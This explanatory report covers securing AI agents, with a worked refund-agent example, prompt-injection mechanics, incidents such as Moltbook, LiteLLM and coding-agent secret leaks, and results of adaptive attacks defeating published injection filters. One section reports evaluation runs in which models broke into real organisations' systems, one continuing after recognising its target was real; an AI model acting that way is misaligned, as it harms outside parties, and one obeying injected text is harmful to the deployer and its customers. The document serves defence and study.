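# Securing AI agents when neither the platform nor input filtering can be trusted

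## What an agent depends on, and the two assumptions

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, using the model's output to call tools and act on other systems. Examples include coding agents, browsing agents and assistants that connect to outside services. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires an agent to keep state between turns and carry out multi-step plans. Most of the security problem arises because, under either definition, the model's output can cause actions in other systems.

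The harness is the software around the model. It turns the model's output into tool calls and contains the logic for permissions and approvals. It runs on a host computer and usually relies on a sandbox (an isolated place to run code), a database, an identity service, tool servers and many third-party software packages. The harness, the host and these other components make up the platform. An agent works in a hostile environment when an attacker can write some of what the agent reads, as with any agent that reads email from the public, or can control part of what the agent runs on or connects to.

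### One refund, step by step

For example, an invented online shop has a support agent that reads 10,000 customer emails a month. The agent looks up orders, issues up to 50 refunds a day of at most $100 each, and replies by email. All figures for the agent are illustrative.

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived with a cracked lid and asks for her $38 back. The harness fetches the email, combines it with the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the available tools into one long text, and sends that text to the model. The model can only return more text, so it cannot open a database or move money itself. Here it returns a request, in a fixed format, to call the order-lookup tool with the number 4417. The harness parses the request, checks that the agent may make such a call, attaches the credential for the order database and sends the query.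 A credential is a key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission, and the harness never needs to send it to the model.

The harness adds the order record to the text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to refund $38 for order 4417. The harness checks the call, attaches the payment key and passes the request to the payment company, which the shop does not run. The payment company verifies the key and pays the refund. The model runs once more and writes a reply to the customer, the harness sends it, and the loop ends.

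The payment company doesn't know why the agent requested a refund. A request to refund a cracked lid and one that an attacker tricked the model into sending look the same to the company because both have a valid key, a real order and an amount under $100.

The following table lists what the support agent reads, holds and can do, and who could tamper with each item.

| | Item | Who could tamper with it |
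|---|---|---|
| Reads | Customer emails | Anyone with an email account |
| Reads | Order records, including free text such as delivery notes | Customers, who fill in some of the fields; staff; anyone who gains write access to the database |
| Reads | System prompt and refund rules | Staff who edit them; anyone who gains control of the harness's configuration |
| Reads | Tool descriptions and tool results | Whoever runs the tool servers or supplies their software packages |
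| Holds | Key to the order database | Anyone who can read the harness's settings, memory or logs, and so copy the key |
| Holds | Key to the payment service | The same people, and anyone who can widen the key's permissions in the payment account |
| Holds | Token for the shop's mailbox | The same people as for the database key, and administrators of the mail service |
| Can do | Look up orders | Anyone whose text steers the model; anyone who can alter the lookup tool |
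| Can do | Issue refunds of up to $100, at most 50 a day | Anyone whose text steers the model; anyone who can change the limits or use a copied payment key |
| Can do | Send email from the shop's address | Anyone whose text steers the model; anyone with the mailbox token |

The agent can pay out up to $5,000 a day, or $150,000 in a 30-day month, without exceeding its permissions. It also has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information outside, a combination practitioners call the lethal trifecta. The shop controls only some of what the table lists. In the Frontier Model Forum's division of labour, the model's developer works on defences against manipulated input, while the deployer, here the shop, restricts the agent's access, isolates it and monitors it. Outside businesses such as the payment company may be able to detect what the agent is authorised to do.

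### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's input. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a document or the result of a tool call.

For example, a customer's email might thank the shop for a quick delivery, then ask any automated assistant to end its reply with the word "pineapple". If the reply ends with "pineapple", the model has treated part of the email as an instruction, and the injection has worked. With a different line in the email, the same mechanism could produce a $100 refund or a copy of someone else's address.

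Prompt injection belongs to an old family of weaknesses, which *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces to designs in which one channel carries both commands and data with no structural boundary between them. The best-known example is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The programmer Simon Willison drew that comparison when he named prompt injection in 2022. Programmers solved SQL injection by setting the structure of the query before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious queries. The database could then no longer parse the user's text as a command. This solution does not carry over directly to prompt injection, because SQL has a grammar that separates code from data and ordinary language has none, so the model processes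 the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text.

Narisetty and colleagues give the threat model now usual in this research. The system prompt is trusted, and so is what the primary user types, although a user can be tricked into pasting in something hostile. Everything else is untrusted, including emails, files, web pages, tool results, other agents' output and the agent's own stored memory. The support agent's user is the shop, so every customer email is untrusted, even the honest ones. The agent still cannot ignore the requests in those emails, because handling them is its job. It has to treat each email as evidence of what a customer wants, without letting the email determine what the shop will do.

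### What the two assumptions leave uncovered

People who deploy agents often rely on one of two assumptions for security. The first is that the platform is correctly configured, meaning that every component the agent runs on and through has the settings its owner intended, does not leak secrets and is not under someone else's control. The second is that a filter will recognise or neutralise malicious input before the model's output can do harm. The filter may be a separate classifier, a special prompt, or training that teaches the model to resist such input.

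A platform's security controls protect an agent only when they are properly implemented. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about the access controls in open standards for connecting agents to tools, whose security ultimately depends on disciplined implementation. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed its agents' keys through a misconfigured database. Trusting the platform is still tempting because configuration is familiar work. An administrator can write down the settings, scan them for errors and give the result to an auditor, and the Forum notes that established security frameworks still apply to the infrastructure under an agent. The controls also behave predictably, so a network rule that blocks an address blocks it every time, regardless of what is in the email.

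Filtering also appeals because it requires no change to the agent. The shop can put a classifier in front of the mailbox and leave the tools, keys and permissions as they are, much like the spam filters companies already run. Filters have also scored well on fixed sets of known attacks, though their scores have tended to drop sharply once attackers adapt to them.

Suppose the shop has a perfect filter that stops every hostile email and passes every honest one. A contractor finds the payment key in an old log file and calls the payment service directly from his own computer. He sends no email and the model never runs, so the filter has nothing to examine. If the $100 limit and the daily count exist only in the harness, they do not restrict him either, and he can refund whatever the key allows.

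Now suppose instead that the platform works perfectly but the filter misses a malicious email. The email causes the model to issue a $95 refund on an order that arrived intact. The amount is under the harness's limit and the payment company accepts the key as valid, so the money goes to the attacker even though every component worked as configured. A tighter sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent has permission to issue refunds.

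Some attacks defeat both assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a tool's output goes straight into the text the model works from, so a compromised tool can inject instructions as well as run malicious code. If an attacker takes over the shop's order-lookup server, the platform is no longer sound, and hostile text reaches the model through a channel that nobody thought to filter.

Chu's survey, a single-author preprint, states the general point as a theorem. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and claims that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. The claim covers only attacks that stay within one layer. Real attacks often cross layers, as the survey stresses, and leave traces on the way. The stolen key and the persuasive email are still fair examples of attacks that stay within one layer.

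Research on agents tends to assume that the platform is sound, but not that input filtering works. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe, the attacker knows the whole design, including the defence, and can keep rewriting the hostile text until it works, but controls neither the model's weights nor the layer that enforces the rules. This is a reasonable way to isolate one problem for study, but an organisation that adopts a defence from this literature is relying on results that assume a sound platform.

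Some failures would remain even if both assumptions held. A model can misread an honest request and refund the wrong order. A customer can also lie about a cracked lid in an email that contains no injected instruction. The shop needs the same protection against that fraud as it did when people answered the mail.

### Older ideas that the defences reuse

Computer security developed most of the necessary vocabulary decades before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for controlling what programs may do with stored information. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions the job needs. This limits the damage from an error or an attack and leaves fewer programs to examine when a permission is misused. The support agent needs to look up orders but not delete them, so its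 database key should not permit deletion. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Saved results from earlier checks are therefore suspect. If the shop withdraws a permission at noon, a check that relies on the morning's result is wrong.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already described a way to do such checking. It reported the conclusions of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Until then the main defence had been a barrier around the machine and its users, which is useless against a malicious user who already has legitimate access. The panel focused on that threat and proposed the reference monitor, which validates every reference by any program to data, devices or other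 programs against a list of authorised types of access. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell system of the day to show how a real machine fails these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check when it acted on a user's behalf, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would also fail, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

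The same requirements make a good test for an agent. A language model cannot be its own reference monitor, since attackers can influence it through the text it reads and nobody can test it completely. A policy check, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules, can come much closer. For the support agent, it might be a page long. Narisetty and colleagues treat the newer agent defences as reference monitors placed at the point where a tool call takes effect. They also use the requirements to classify failures. A side channel is a failure of complete mediation, while rules written by a language model are hard to verify. The contractor's copied payment key is another failure of complete mediation, because it lets him reach the money without going through the shop's check.

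The last idea is that an attacker can misuse a permission without holding it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

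The user had no right to access that file and didn't need one, because the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it couldn't specify which authority it was using for which file. Hardy's colleagues first added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name an object and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a token for a file the user was allowed to write to, and the compiler would keep a separate token for the statistics file.

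An agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy, like the compiler. An attacker who cannot issue refunds can write text that leads the agent to issue one with its own authority. The agent's position is if anything worse than the compiler's, because Tymshare's users could influence one file name, whereas a customer's email can influence which tool the model calls and with what values.

### Agents on hostile hosts in the 1990s

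Anderson stated that the reference monitor concept assumes reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. In the 1990s, researchers studying mobile agents had to consider what happens when the machine itself is hostile. Mobile agents were programs that could suspend themselves on one computer, travel across a network and resume on another, for instance to compare prices at several sellers. They contained no language model, but they acted with their owners' authority on computers that strangers ran.

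*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, listed what a hostile platform could do to a visiting agent. Such a platform could pose as another platform, refuse service, watch every instruction the agent executed, or alter the agent's code, data and messages, for example by changing a "sell" to a "buy". Most systems of the time assumed that the agent's home platform was trustworthy and free of exploitable flaws. The guide concluded that an agent on a hostile platform was "completely susceptible" and could at best detect the tampering afterwards. A digital signature would reveal changes to the agent's code, but no general method revealed changes to its working state. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018, saying that computing environments had become much more complex.

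Agents had particular difficulty keeping secrets. Yee (1997) observed in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that, with standard designs, a malicious server could read an agent's entire internal state, so the agent could not keep a cryptographic key from it. Sander and Tschudin reported in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (1998) that people generally believed only tamper-resistant hardware could keep mobile code's computation private. Their work became the starting point for a cryptographic alternative, in which the owner encrypts the function the agent is to compute, the host runs the encrypted version on its own input, and only the owner can decrypt the result. A later paper from IBM Research, *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, argued that this works only if the host learns nothing from the computation, and that giving the host any output requires at least minimal trust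 in a third party. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, surveying the use of mobile agents for secure transactions, concluded that the untrusted host was apparently the hardest security problem.

The support agent runs on a platform the shop chose, but its exposure is similar to that of an agent that moves between strangers' computers. The harness handles every key and every email in readable form, and the packages inside it come from people the shop has never met. Jansen and Karygiannis advised the owner of an agent in that position to restrict the sensitive transactions it may carry out. For the shop, this favours limits that a compromised component cannot lift. Someone who takes over the harness can remove a refund cap written into it, but not one that the payment company enforces.

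## Checking the assumption that the platform is correctly configured

To check a platform's configuration, an administrator can first list every setting the agent's safety depends on, then test each one from outside by attempting the action it should block and seeing whether it fails, and finally work out what the agent, or someone holding its keys, could do if that setting were not in force. The tests are necessary because the settings file and the vendor's documentation show only how the platform is meant to behave.

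For the shop's support agent, the list might begin like this:

| Setting the shop relies on | Test from outside | Consequence if the setting is not in force |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's database key can only read orders | Use the key to change a dummy order | Anyone who steers the agent can alter orders and delivery notes |
| The order database rejects strangers | Query it with nothing but what the shop's website sends to every visitor | Strangers can read customers' addresses, and perhaps write text that the agent will read |
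| The payment company rejects refunds above $100 | Request a $101 refund on a dummy order, bypassing the harness | Only the harness's own cap limits a refund, and a copied key avoids that cap |
| The sandbox can contact only the database, the payment company and the mail server | Open a command line inside the sandbox and try to load some other web page | Malicious code can send keys and customer data anywhere |
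| The harness runs only the three listed tools | Make a test copy of the agent request a fourth | An injected email can reach every tool on the machine |
| The installed packages are the versions the shop reviewed | Compare their checksums with recorded ones | Code that nobody at the shop has examined handles every key |

A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone changes the file. The last column shows where to start. In this shop, the payment limit probably comes first, because without it a single tool call could pay out more than the $5,000 a day that the agent's normal limits allow.

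### Missing access rules at Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, kept its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets a website's visitors query them directly. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that he had AI write all of the site's code. At the end of January 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found the database's key in the JavaScript files that the site sends to every browser, according to their report, *Hacking Moltbook*.

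Publishing that key is normal with Supabase. The key only identifies the project, while row-level security controls what each request may do. The database's owner attaches rules to a table, and the database applies them to every row that a request touches. In the shop's order table, one rule might let a logged-in customer read only the rows with her own customer number, and another might let only staff change them. A stranger who used the public key to request all orders would then get an empty list. Moltbook's tables had no such rules, so anyone with the public key could read or overwrite every row.

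Wiz tested this by requesting a few agents' records, which should have produced an empty result or an error. Instead, the database returned the agents' secret tokens, any one of which was enough to take over an account. It exposed about 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained OpenAI keys that agents had sent each other. The token count overstates the number of people affected, since about 17,000 owners had registered all the agents and the site did not limit how many one person could create.

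Anyone could also edit any post. Wiz confirmed this by changing one after Moltbook's first fixes had blocked reading of the sensitive tables. Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes in about three hours because each of the first three left some tables or permissions open. Testing whether one table can be read therefore doesn't show whether it can be written to, or whether other tables are secure.

This error invalidated both assumptions. An attacker with a stolen token could post as the agent without any model running, as the contractor in the earlier example could use the shop's payment key. An attacker with write access could put instructions into posts that thousands of agents read, including posts by accounts with high reputations. Such an edit would have gone straight to the database, bypassing any filter on the site's submission form. A filter run by each reading agent would have received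 the text but would still have had to recognise the attack.

Wiz demonstrated the access and reported no attacker using it. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same error, so it was not hard to find. The shop could easily make the same mistake. If its order table lacked access rules, a stranger could read every customer's address and write a delivery note telling the agent to issue a refund.

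### Restrictions that the software does not enforce

Software can also ignore a restriction that an administrator has set correctly. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for penetration testing, found a case of this in 2026 while attacking coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developers connect such agents to a code repository so that they run automatically when a stranger reports a bug or proposes a change. These jobs often have access to secrets, such as the keys for publishing the software. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported that Meged tested the vendors' own repositories, using the settings that the vendors ship by default or, in Google's case, recommend for jobs that process untrusted input.

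Google described a fault in its agent, Gemini CLI, in *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Gemini CLI has a mode in which it runs tools without asking for approval. Google advised operators whose jobs handle strangers' bug reports to give the agent a strict list of permitted commands, but in this mode the program ignored the detailed entries in the list. An operator who had permitted only the command that prints text had in effect permitted every command. When no person was present, the program also automatically loaded configuration files from whatever folder it was working on, even if the folder came from a stranger's proposed change.

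In Anderson's terms, the check existed but was not always invoked. Reviewing the settings would not have revealed the fault, because the list was there and its entries were correct. An operator could have found it by having the agent try a harmless command that was not on the list, in the same mode as the real job.

The mode matters because protections can differ within a single product. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a research paper found that some coding tools do not turn on their sandbox by default, and that the graphical and command-line versions of the same tool may use different controls. An administrator who tests the tool on a laptop may therefore learn little about the protections on the server where the agent works.

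### Safe steps that combine unsafely

In Anthropic's workflow, two decisions that were each reasonable alone combined to create a vulnerability. One part of the harness approved a command because it looked safe, and another part published the command's output on the public discussion page by default. Together, they could expose a secret from the job. Meged described prompt injection as only the delivery mechanism and attributed the vulnerability to how the harness's decisions built on one another.

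Anthropic fixed each fault as Meged reported it, and he then found another route. In *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Witts (2026) counted three successive vulnerabilities in a pipeline that already had 23 checks against malicious commands. Meged said the final route left no logs and made no connection to an attacker's machine, so a network monitor looking for such a connection would have missed it.

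OpenAI's agent, Codex, had a related weakness in workflows with two stages that shared a folder. An attacker could influence a file during the first stage, and the second stage, which had wider permissions, loaded it as trusted instructions. OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs. This removes the shared folder, so it should also stop undiscovered variants of the attack.

Novee has a commercial reason to stress how general the problem is, but the vendors' responses support its findings. Anthropic paid bounties, Google published its own advisory and all three companies released fixes. Organisations that run similar default configurations may still be at risk, as eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* warned.

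Meged recommends tracing every path from the agent's output, or anything else the agent can influence, to a later stage with different privileges. Suppose the support agent adds a short summary of each case to the order record. Every night, an accounting program reads the summaries, uses a second model to identify customers who are still owed money, and pays them with a key that has no $100 limit. The harness allows the summary because it is only text, and the accounting program accepts it because it comes from the shop's own database. A customer's email could then lead to a $5,000 payment, even though both programs had passed review.

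To look for such paths, the shop can send its agent an email containing an unusual word and then search its systems for that word. For each place the word turns up, the administrator checks which program reads the text and what that program is allowed to do. The search will miss paths where a model has rephrased the text, so the shop should also trace the data by hand through the programs that handle money.

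### Isolation that was believed but absent

Missing isolation is harder to notice than a missing permission, because an open network connection changes nothing until a program uses it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the environments. Anthropic believed the test machines were cut off from the internet and told the models in its prompt that they had no access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected. Anthropic learned of this in July 2026.

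Models searching for the hidden text gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, models in four runs of one exercise obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it began reviewing old records on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

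No attacker took part in these incidents and no prompt injection caused them, so an input filter would not have helped. The agents were carrying out the task they were given, but the boundary meant to contain them did not exist. By July 30 Anthropic had traced the three incidents to six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, about one in 23,500. A long record of uneventful runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent's isolation works, because most runs may never test it.

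The models' judgement was no substitute for the missing boundary. The prompt's false statement about the internet led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued. Only an internal research model stopped when the evidence showed that its target was real. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

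Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. The company has an interest in that reading, and it said it was arranging an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The immediate cause is less open to dispute, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet path before the exercises and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

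The first of those checks, in the sandbox row of the table above, is to open a command line in the environment where the agent will run and try to reach an outside address by each available route. If another company runs the environment, the list should also name the person responsible for each setting and the date of the last test. If the shop rents its sandbox, it should try to load a web page from inside it, even if the contract or welcome email says that outside access is off.

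### Compromised components

Correct settings give little protection if the software handling the keys contains an attacker's code. LiteLLM is an open-source package that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models, so it often handles the keys to several services. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* cites 95 million downloads in one month.

On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two altered versions of the package. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff), the company's own account, says the two versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, quarantined them. Counting all versions, the package then averaged about 2,200 downloads a minute, so even a short exposure could reach many machines. The malicious code started automatically, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. GitLab's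 *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) says anyone who had installed and run either version should assume that every credential the package could reach had leaked, and replace them all.

LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a scanner that it ran automatically as a security check, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, which repeats the project's own summary. GitLab adds that the scanner had exposed an access token. Once the attacker had control, even the project's public channels became unreliable. FutureSearch, whose team first alerted PyPI, recorded in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the owner's account closed the public report of the problem while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

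If the shop's harness had installed one of these versions, the malicious code could have taken the database, payment and mailbox credentials without any customer sending an email. The shop's sandbox might have stopped the theft if its network rules actually blocked unlisted addresses. LiteLLM customers who used the official container image were unaffected, because that image fixes the exact version of each package it contains. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the project later rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and published checksums for the versions it had audited.

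Agents also load skills and tool servers, which ordinary software does not have. A skill is a bundle of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to learn a new task. A tool server is a program that offers tools for the agent to call. As with any compromised tool, both their text and their code can be dangerous. The shop has to review a skill's wording as carefully as its code, because a scanner that checks only for malicious code could pass a skill that instructs the support agent to copy customers' addresses into its replies.

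### Evidence from OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their files and messages, has produced the largest public record of such failures. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied what its users and developers reported. They began with more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 issues labelled as security-related in the project's repository. After filtering the posts with two language models and reviewing the candidates by hand, they kept 162 posts and 180 issues. They then labelled each report with one or more weaknesses from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

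The result was 521 labels covering 59 types of weakness. Access control accounted for 35.3% of the labels, exposure of sensitive data for 18.4%, injection for 16.7%, and unsafe execution (including malicious skills and packages) for 11.7%. The remaining labels, about 18%, covered stored secrets, network settings, runaway use of resources, and poor monitoring. One Reddit post warned of more than 900 control interfaces open to the internet and leaking keys and chats. Another described developers installing something that quietly took their cloud credentials.

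These percentages are shares of labels, so they do not measure how often attacks succeed or how much harm they do. The reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and public forums leave out most of what happens inside companies. The injection group also mixes prompt injection with ordinary failures to validate input. Even so, only about a sixth of the labels fall in the group that an input filter might address directly. That share may somewhat understate injection's importance, because Akhond and colleagues observe that data exposure often follows from injection or from an access failure.

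Formal security advisories support the same conclusion. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The gateway, which is the network interface to the agent, accounted for 25.7% of them, and the channels that deliver messages accounted for 25.3%. Another 16.4%, or 77 advisories, concerned the component that decides which commands the agent may run, so this component needs testing like the rest of the software.

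Many owners leave these weaknesses exposed to the internet. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports that anyone could contact more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations online, that over 30,000 of them showed material security risks, and that at least 15,000 could be taken over directly through known flaws. These figures are second-hand and will have changed as owners installed updates.

### What managed platforms and automated checks can catch

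A company may not have to do all this itself. It can rent a managed platform, whose supplier maintains the settings, and run a scanner that compares its configuration with a list of known mistakes. This would have worked for some of the failures above. A scanner can find a missing access rule on a database table, for example, and Wiz recommends that AI coding assistants turn on row-level security by default and that hosting platforms scan for exposed keys. Registries also help. PyPI quarantined the altered LiteLLM versions, and its security systems removed the package that Anthropic's model had published, although 15 systems ran that package in the roughly one hour it was online.

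For a small shop with no security staff, good defaults and a scanner are probably the most useful measures. They work best when a single setting is wrong and the correct value is the same for everyone. A scanner is less effective when the correct value depends on what the owner wants. Internet access is right for some test environments and wrong for others, so a scanner could not have flagged Anthropic's open connection unless someone had first specified that this environment should have none. A scanner that reads settings would also have missed the fault in Gemini CLI, where the setting was correct but the program did not apply it.

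Installing updates quickly and installing them slowly both carry risks. Customers who had locked their package versions escaped the LiteLLM attack. Google's automated job for GitHub normally installs the latest Gemini CLI, so most users got the security fix automatically, but those who had locked an older version stayed vulnerable until they changed it. The shop could lock its versions, wait a few days before installing routine updates, and install urgent security fixes at once. Somebody would then have to read the advisories and decide which updates are urgent.

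A fix can also change how the rest of the system behaves. The OSV advisory warns that some jobs may fail silently after the Gemini CLI update until their operators revise the list of permitted commands. Jobs that relied on automatic trust also stop loading their local settings until the operator declares the folder trusted. If a job reads untrusted input, Google tells operators to strengthen the workflow before declaring the folder trusted. An operator in a hurry to get a stalled job running could skip that step, which would bring back much of the old risk.

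Changes of this kind add up to configuration drift, in which a running system gradually departs from the one that somebody checked. Drift can happen without an attacker, as when the shop's manager raises the refund limit to $500 for a holiday sale and forgets to lower it, or an engineer opens the sandbox's network for an afternoon to install a package. New flaws can also become known even if the software stays the same. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 published OpenClaw advisories by May 15, 132 more than a month earlier. An owner who had checked an installation against every known flaw on April 15 would have had an average of more than four new ones a day to consider. Part of that increase reflects how many people were looking for flaws, since OpenClaw had become very popular.

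The remaining flaws that are hardest to remove come from combinations of parts. A scanner can confirm that the order lookup only reads, that the mail tool sends only from the shop's address, and that the agent may use both. It would report no error, although together the two tools can email one customer's address to another. Managed platforms also have this problem, since the workflows Meged broke belonged to the companies that had designed the agents. Meged advises organisations to "read the defaults, not the documentation" when they deploy an agent.

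The shop can rerun its outside tests automatically after every update and daily between updates. A daily request for a $101 refund on a dummy order would show by the next morning that someone had left the holiday limit in place. These tests cover only the failures someone anticipated. For the others, the shop has to assume that settings will sometimes fail, and it has to restrict in advance what the agent's keys can do when that happens.

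## Checking the assumption that hostile input can be filtered out

The shop can test a network rule by trying to reach a blocked address. A filter for hostile text is harder to test, because an attacker whose email fails can reword the request and try again. To judge a filter, the shop needs to know how often attacks get through, how hard the testers tried, and what the reported rate measures. A filter that lets through 2% of hostile emails is far worse than one that lets 2% of attackers succeed when each may try 15 times.

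### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which fix a query's structure before a visitor's text arrives. If someone types a command to delete the table into the order number field on the shop's website, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

The closest equivalent for an agent is to put the shop's instructions first, mark where the email begins and ends, and tell the model to treat everything between the marks as data. But the marks are part of the same stream of text as the email, and whether the model treats them as boundaries depends on tendencies it acquired in training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes indirect injection to models' inability to reliably tell the user's instructions from outside data.

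The StruQ defence trained a model to ignore instructions in the data part of its input. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still made the model print the attacker's chosen phrase in every case they tested. Their automated attacker usually beat defences of this type by imitating the system prompt.

The support agent also has to let the customer's email determine whether it looks up an order, pays a refund or only apologises, whereas a prepared statement runs the same query whatever the visitor types. He and colleagues contrast this with a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and the model can refuse. An agent that refuses every suspicious email will also fail any customer whose genuine complaint appears alongside the suspicious text. Designs such as CaMeL restore something like a prepared statement using code outside the model, and they don't depend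 on recognising hostile text.

### How the filters work

The easiest filters to add are special prompts, which the shop could set up in an afternoon. Spotlighting marks off or encodes the untrusted text, such as a customer's email, and tells the model not to obey any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last.

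A detector is a separate model, usually a small one, that labels text as safe or unsafe before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's output afterwards. It can miss hostile text and flag harmless text. Suppose 20 of the shop's 10,000 monthly emails are hostile, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate emails. It will flag 18 of the hostile emails and let two reach the agent. It will also flag about 100 legitimate emails, so roughly five in six of the flagged emails that staff review will be from ordinary customers.

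Some detectors depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the data rather than the user.

Developers can also train the model to resist prompt injection. They show it inputs that contain injections and reward it for doing what it would have done without them. A company that rents its model cannot do this, but it can choose a model that was trained this way.

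### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Until recently, researchers usually tested these filters with a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general attack program that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried in October 2025 to break 12 published defences as a determined attacker would. For each defence they chose whichever of four methods seemed most likely to work:

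- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes in wording will bring the desired output closer.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its attacks succeed.
- Search keeps a pool of attacks, asks a language model to vary them, and retains the variants that score best.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, in this case more than 500 participants in an online contest.

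All four propose an attack, try it, score the result, revise the attack and repeat. The table gives the best automated result Nasr and colleagues reported for each defence. Two of the 12 defences protect against jailbreaks rather than injections.

| Kind of filter | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Special prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Special prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
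| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Detector with a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Detector with a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Most of these defences first appeared with reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2%.

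These percentages are the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded after the attacker had refined it, so they do not measure the chance that a single hostile email works. They come from different test sets, and Nasr and colleagues caution against using them to rank the defences. The automated attackers also had advantages that a stranger writing to the shop would lack, such as a large computing budget and, when attacking detectors, access to the detector's confidence score after every try. The human contestants had much less information but still did better. On a selected group of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

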